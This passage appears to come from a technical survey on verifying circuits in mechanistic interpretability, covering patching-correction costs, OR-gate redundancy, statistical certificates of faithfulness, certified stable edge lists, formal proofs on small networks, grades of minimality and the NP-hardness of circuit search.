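| Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
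| Second-order correction in four steps | 1.31% | 131.5 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons in four steps took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. A GPU can patch many components in parallel, but the study ran the second-order calculations one after another. In a separate measurement on Qwen3-8B, one such calculation took as long as about 15 exact checks. The comparison shows that an approximation can take longer than the check it replaces, but it did not test the reliability score, because neurons were chosen by the size of their estimates.

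A second version of GUIDED-AP learns from earlier prompts which attention heads attribution patching tends to be inaccurate for, and uses this to choose what to check on new prompts. Where this helped at the smallest budget, it would need a projected 1,900 to 24,000 prompts to save as much computation as it initially used. Circuit studies often use only a few hundred prompts, and ordinary verification is the better choice for those studies.

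The same record can correct a head's average effect over a whole dataset without further patching. This correction reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual recall in two models. But on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B it raised the error by 52%, perhaps because the method had learned mostly from heads with large estimates.

### Where checks of single components fail

The decision rule assumes that a check always gives the right answer. Activation patching measures the exact effect of changing one component, but that effect can be zero for a component that takes part in the behaviour. If two heads form an OR gate, noising either one alone changes nothing, so the check rejects both.

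The rule can allow for this. If a check wrongly rejects a true component with probability r, the researcher should check candidates with p between

c / (M(1 − r)) and (S − c) / (S + rM).

With the original costs of 20, 5 and 1, the limits change as follows.

| Share of true components that the check rejects | Leave out below | Include unchecked above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.44 |
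| 50% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When redundancy is common, the probability above which a researcher should include a component without checking it falls quickly, because the check is too likely to reject a true component. A check that rejects three quarters of the true components is not worth the effort assumed here.

Adding denoising recovers the inputs to an OR gate, but it doubles the work each check takes. In the original example, this raises the lower cut-off from 0.05 to 0.10. Patching components in pairs could reveal more, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and 32,000 edges form about 512 million.

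Kramár and colleagues note that their measure of success shares this weakness. They count a component as important if patching it alone has a large effect, so their list of true components may omit one if later components compensate for its loss. Their bound on unchecked effects has the same weakness. Suppose patching either of two heads alone has no effect, but patching both has an effect of 1. With q at 0.01, subsampling gives each head an expected effect of 0.01, and the bound can fall almost to zero while both remain outside the circuit.

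Accurate estimates of individual effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit either. However, Zhang and Wang found that the multi-step version of their correction produced circuits that beat those of EAP and EAP-IG on both of MIB's faithfulness scores in five of six combinations of model and task.

The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B. The correction reduced the error for the five most important heads from 16.5% to 6.6%, but the circuits built from corrected edge scores matched the full model less closely than EAP's did, with an average distance from perfect faithfulness of 0.054 compared with 0.045 for EAP. Testing a finished circuit as a whole takes only one ablated run per prompt pair, rather than thousands of separate checks. This test can expose such a failure but does not identify which components caused it.

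## What statistical and formal guarantees cost

Running a finished circuit on a sample of prompts gives an estimate of its faithfulness, which would differ slightly with another sample. A statistical guarantee limits how far the estimate can be from the true average. A formal proof covers every input in a given range, but so far this works only for very small networks.

### Certifying a single score

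*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a circuit's score as an average over a population of tests. The researcher specifies how to draw the inputs and choose the interventions, and each test produces a score between 0 and 1. For IOI, that score is the share of the logit difference recovered by denoising the circuit's heads, clipped to that range.

If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded numbers, gives the sample size:

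n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the half-width of the interval around the observed average, and δ is the acceptable chance that the interval misses the true average. With both at 0.05, n is 3.69/0.005, or 738 tests. Halving ε takes four times as many tests.

The formula is valid only if the researcher checks the interval once. Suppose the researcher instead checks it after every 100 tests and stops as soon as it lies entirely above 0.90. Each check adds another chance that a lucky run of prompts has pushed the interval too high, so the total risk of a false certificate can exceed 5%. If the researcher keeps testing and checking, an interval will eventually miss the true average.

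A *confidence sequence* solves this. It gives an interval after every test, and all of these intervals contain the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. Asiaee's simpler version builds on Hoeffding's inequality and gives the interval after test n an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²). With δ = 0.05, that is about 3% for the first interval and 0.8% for the second, and the probabilities for all the intervals add up to 5%. These smaller error probabilities make the intervals wider. For a circuit with an average score of 0.972, a single planned check would need 356 tests to bring the lower limit up to 0.90, while the sequence needs 1,875.

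A version based on betting does much better when the scores vary little. For each possible average m, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the true average is not m. Each score multiplies the gambler's capital by 1 + λ(score − m), where the gambler chooses λ using only earlier scores. If m is the true average, the game is fair, so the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out m once the capital reaches 20.

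Suppose m is 0.90, every score is 0.972 and λ is 0.5, the largest bet Asiaee allows. Each test multiplies the capital by 1.036, so the capital passes 20 after 85 tests. Real scores vary and the bets start at zero, so reaching 20 in practice takes somewhat more tests.

Asiaee tried both kinds of sequence on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, with a limit of 2,000 tests.

| Circuit | Tests to certify 0.90, betting | Tests to certify 0.95, betting | Tests to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Average recovery |
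|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 110 | 840 | Over 2,000 | 0.964 |
| 7 heads | 118 | 1,545 | Over 2,000 | 0.959 |
| 9 heads | 104 | 413 | 1,973 | 0.970 |
| 11 heads | 104 | 369 | 1,954 | 0.971 |
| 13 heads | 102 | 357 | 1,875 | 0.972 |

The betting method certified the 13-head circuit at 0.90 after 102 tests and at 0.95 after 357. The Hoeffding sequence certified none of the circuits at 0.95. The number of tests rises steeply as the target approaches the true average, which is why the seven-head circuit needed 1,545 tests.

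These certificates provide little information about missed components. The three-head circuit passed at 0.90 almost as quickly as the 13-head one, although the manual circuit has 26 heads. The three heads are Name Movers, which act late in the network, so their clean activations already contain the results of the earlier heads' computations. The score is also capped at 1, so a circuit that reaches 110% because it lacks the Negative Name Movers gets the same score as one that matches the model exactly.

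Asiaee also allows researchers to concentrate on interventions that have exposed failures before. To keep the certificate valid, they must still draw some tests from the original population and weight every score to correct for the uneven sampling. In five matched runs on a small image classifier, this directed sampling needed more tests than ordinary random sampling. Showing that a poor score was below 0.70 took a median of 118 tests with directed sampling and 88 with random sampling. Showing that a good score was at least 0.90 took 3,800 with directed sampling and 1,217 with random sampling.

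### Certifying every edge

Certifying each edge's effect takes far more computation, because each edge needs its own patched runs and its own share of the allowed error probability. The next table uses the fixed-sample formula with a half-width of 0.05, 95% overall confidence and a Bonferroni correction.

| What the researcher certifies | Tests for each | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|
| One finished circuit | 738 | 738 |
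| Each edge in ACDC's 68-edge Greater-Than circuit | 1,582 | About 108,000 |
| Each of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small | 2,813 | About 90 million |

The correction raises the number of tests per edge by a factor of only 3.8, because the sample size depends on δ only logarithmically. The rest of the increase comes from having 32,000 edges to test. Betting would reduce the number of tests, but not enough. Even if an irrelevant edge scored exactly zero on every test, the capital would have to reach 640,000 instead of 20 to rule out an effect of 0.05. At the largest allowed bet, that takes 542 tests per edge, or 17 million in total.

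A half-width of 0.05 is also coarse for single edges. Syed and colleagues drew their example IOI circuit using a cut-off of 0.077 in logit difference, about 0.01 of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs in the John and Mary example. Narrowing the half-width to 0.01 would take 25 times as many tests, or 2.25 billion for the whole model.

It is therefore practical to check a finished circuit for edges with no measurable effect, but not to rule out missed edges one at a time. The 108,000 tests for the Greater-Than circuit must use prompts that were not used to select its 68 edges; otherwise the correction would have to cover all 32,000 candidates. The subset-sampling bound of Kramár and colleagues needs fewer runs to limit the effects of what remains outside a circuit, but only because it assumes that effects are nearly additive.

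### Guaranteeing a stable edge list

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee about the choice of components instead of their effects. It states that small changes to the prompt set would not alter the decision to include or exclude a component. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each prompt with probability p and run the discovery method on the prompts that remain. Repeat this many times.
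2. For each component, estimate the probability that a run includes it.
3. Certify the component as *in* if this probability is above a threshold τ, and as *out* if it is below 1 − τ. Otherwise abstain, which leaves the component out of the circuit.

Each certified decision then holds, at a chosen confidence level, for any prompt set that differs from the original by at most r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

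r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down.

With p at 0.90 and τ at 0.91, r is 5. Raising τ further can increase r to 6 at most. With p at 0.99, r can reach 68, but each run would then keep an average of only one prompt from a set of 100. Protection against more than a few changes therefore requires a large prompt set.

The procedure requires repeated discovery runs, so it is probably practical only with fast methods. Anani and colleagues used EAP-IG for their GPT-2 small tests, which included IOI and Greater-Than. The certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than the ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy. Many of the edges left out were presumably spurious.

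A stable decision can still be wrong. If noising gives both inputs to an OR gate a score of zero on every prompt, every run excludes them and the procedure certifies their exclusion. A true component that matters on only a few prompts will appear in only some runs, so the procedure will probably abstain and leave it out of the circuit.

### Proofs over continuous ranges

Statistical guarantees allow exceptions, because a circuit with a high average can still fail on particular inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses neural network verifiers, programs that try to prove a property for every input in a region. The region consists of all inputs within a distance ε of some given examples. A circuit passes if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output throughout the region. (In this setting, δ is a difference in outputs, not an error probability.)

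Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time, but this property involves both the full network and the circuit, so the researchers join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For the proof about inputs, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier tries to show that their outputs never differ by more than δ.

A similar encoding handles patching. The circuit runs on a fixed input, and every component outside it takes its value from the full network, which runs on a second input that can vary within the region. A proof then covers every replacement value that inputs in the region can produce, not just zeros, averages or values from a sample of donor prompts.

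The researchers ran a greedy search on four small image networks with two kinds of check. One tested the circuit on three sampled images, and the other required a proof for the regions around those images. These are the results for the input guarantee.

| Task | Components in the network | Average circuit size, sampled → proved | Average time, sampled → proved | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region |
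|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 → 15.8 | 0.3 s → 612 s | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 → 29.6 | 0.1 s → 991 s | 27.6% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 → 19.2 | 0.2 s → 2,971 s | 46.5% |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 → 6.8 | 0.01 s → 180 s | 9.5% |

The proofs required only a few more components, but most of the sampled circuits failed on some input close to the images used to find them. By the stricter standard that a circuit must work on every nearby input, the sampled circuits had therefore missed some of the additional components.

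Circuit size depends heavily on the standard. Raising ε from 0.005 to 0.05 on the digit network increased the average circuit from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. A guarantee over a wide region can thus require almost the entire network, and a circuit that large explains little. On CIFAR-10, the patching proofs used a tighter tolerance than the input proofs. The resulting circuits contained an average of 66 of the 72 filters and took about 90 minutes each to compute.

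These experiments used networks far smaller than a language model. The greedy search on CIFAR-10 averaged about 41 seconds per filter. At that speed, one pass through the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small would take 15 days, and each proof would be much harder on a network that large. Even on CIFAR-10, the verifier timed out on 31% of the final checks of circuits found with zero or mean patching. It is also less clear what region would be useful for text, since most points between two word embeddings don't correspond to any word.

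### Four grades of minimality

A proof of faithfulness doesn't exclude spurious components, because the full network is always faithful to itself. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore defines four grades of minimality and illustrates them with a toy network. It has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0 otherwise.
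- v₆ always outputs 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it matches the network's output on every input.

| Grade | Requirement | Example | Most checks needed for 32,000 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one component breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ | 15 |
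| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | About 512 million |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ | 32,000, under a condition explained below |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | v₁ | No practical limit |

A quasi-minimal circuit takes few checks because a binary search can find it, but the search identifies only one necessary component.

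A locally minimal circuit can still contain unnecessary components. In the circuit with v₁, v₂ and v₃, removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both does no harm because they cancel each other out. A search that tests one component at a time will keep both.

Subset minimality excludes such pairs, but it can take fewer checks than local minimality. It requires only one greedy pass if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. If the search could not remove a component when more of the network was intact, it cannot remove that component later, so a second pass is unnecessary. Ordinary faithfulness scores are not monotonic, since adding a Negative Name Mover can lower them. The combined input and patching guarantee is monotonic if the patching region includes the input region and any mixture of activations from that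 region also counts as possible. The second condition is strong, because activations from two different inputs may never occur together.

To find the smallest faithful circuit, the researchers look for *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. No faithful circuit can therefore be smaller than the smallest selection of components that meets this condition, and if that selection is itself faithful, it is a smallest circuit. On the digit network, testing sets of up to three neurons took thousands of verifier calls per image. GPT-2 small has more than five trillion sets of three edges.

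The smallest faithful circuit can leave out redundant components, as with OR gates. In the toy network, this circuit is v₁ alone, but v₂ and v₄ together produce the same output by another route.

### Which searches are intractable

Faster verifiers would speed up each check, but some circuit searches would be hard even if each check were fast. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that many of these search problems are *NP-hard* for multilayer perceptrons with individual neurons as components. No algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

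| Question | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Do some k or fewer neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-hard | Harder still |
| Does removing some k or fewer neurons change the output? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Can patching some k or fewer neurons produce a chosen output? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Do some k or fewer neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
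| Which circuit is sufficient and quasi-minimal? | Polynomial time | Unknown |

The difficulty generally remains even if the network is shallow or the answer only has to be approximate in one of several natural senses. For the first four questions, Adolfi and colleagues rule out, under standard assumptions, fast algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer. They also rule out fast algorithms that can come as close as desired in percentage terms, and three kinds of fast probabilistic algorithm. The percentage result does not by itself exclude a fast algorithm that guarantees a circuit no more than, say, twice the minimum size.

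ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may contain many unnecessary components. They suggest this helps explain why its results vary so much between tasks and settings.

Their results apply to the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. For known inputs, researchers can translate the first three questions into logic problems for which good solvers already exist. The version of the first question that covers all inputs is harder and probably has no efficient translation of this kind.

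A researcher who suspects that a group of neurons contains redundant components, or backups, can check whether the output stays the same when any k neurons in the group are removed. This is hard for a large group but manageable for a small one. Ten neurons have only 1,024 possible subsets, so the researcher can test them all.

### The metric is still a choice

Asiaee notes that a certificate applies to a particular measure and population, and does not show that the measure captures the mechanism. One experiment tested a reduced image network that kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. Each test replaced some of these units' activations with their values on another image. When each activation had a 10% chance of being replaced, the reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time, and the betting method certified it at 0.90 after 64 tests. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to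 69%. Both agreement figures can be correct because they were measured at different replacement rates.

The choice of measure can matter as much. In a related test with a 50% chance of swapping, fidelity was 0.674 when measured by prediction agreement and 0.578 by a capped KL divergence. The confidence intervals did not overlap, so more tests would not have eliminated the difference.

Formal proofs depend on similar choices. The input proofs set every component outside the circuit to zero, so they cannot show whether the circuit would stay faithful with other replacement values. The worse of two circuits also sometimes scores higher on faithfulness, so a researcher could certify both scores correctly and still choose the wrong circuit.
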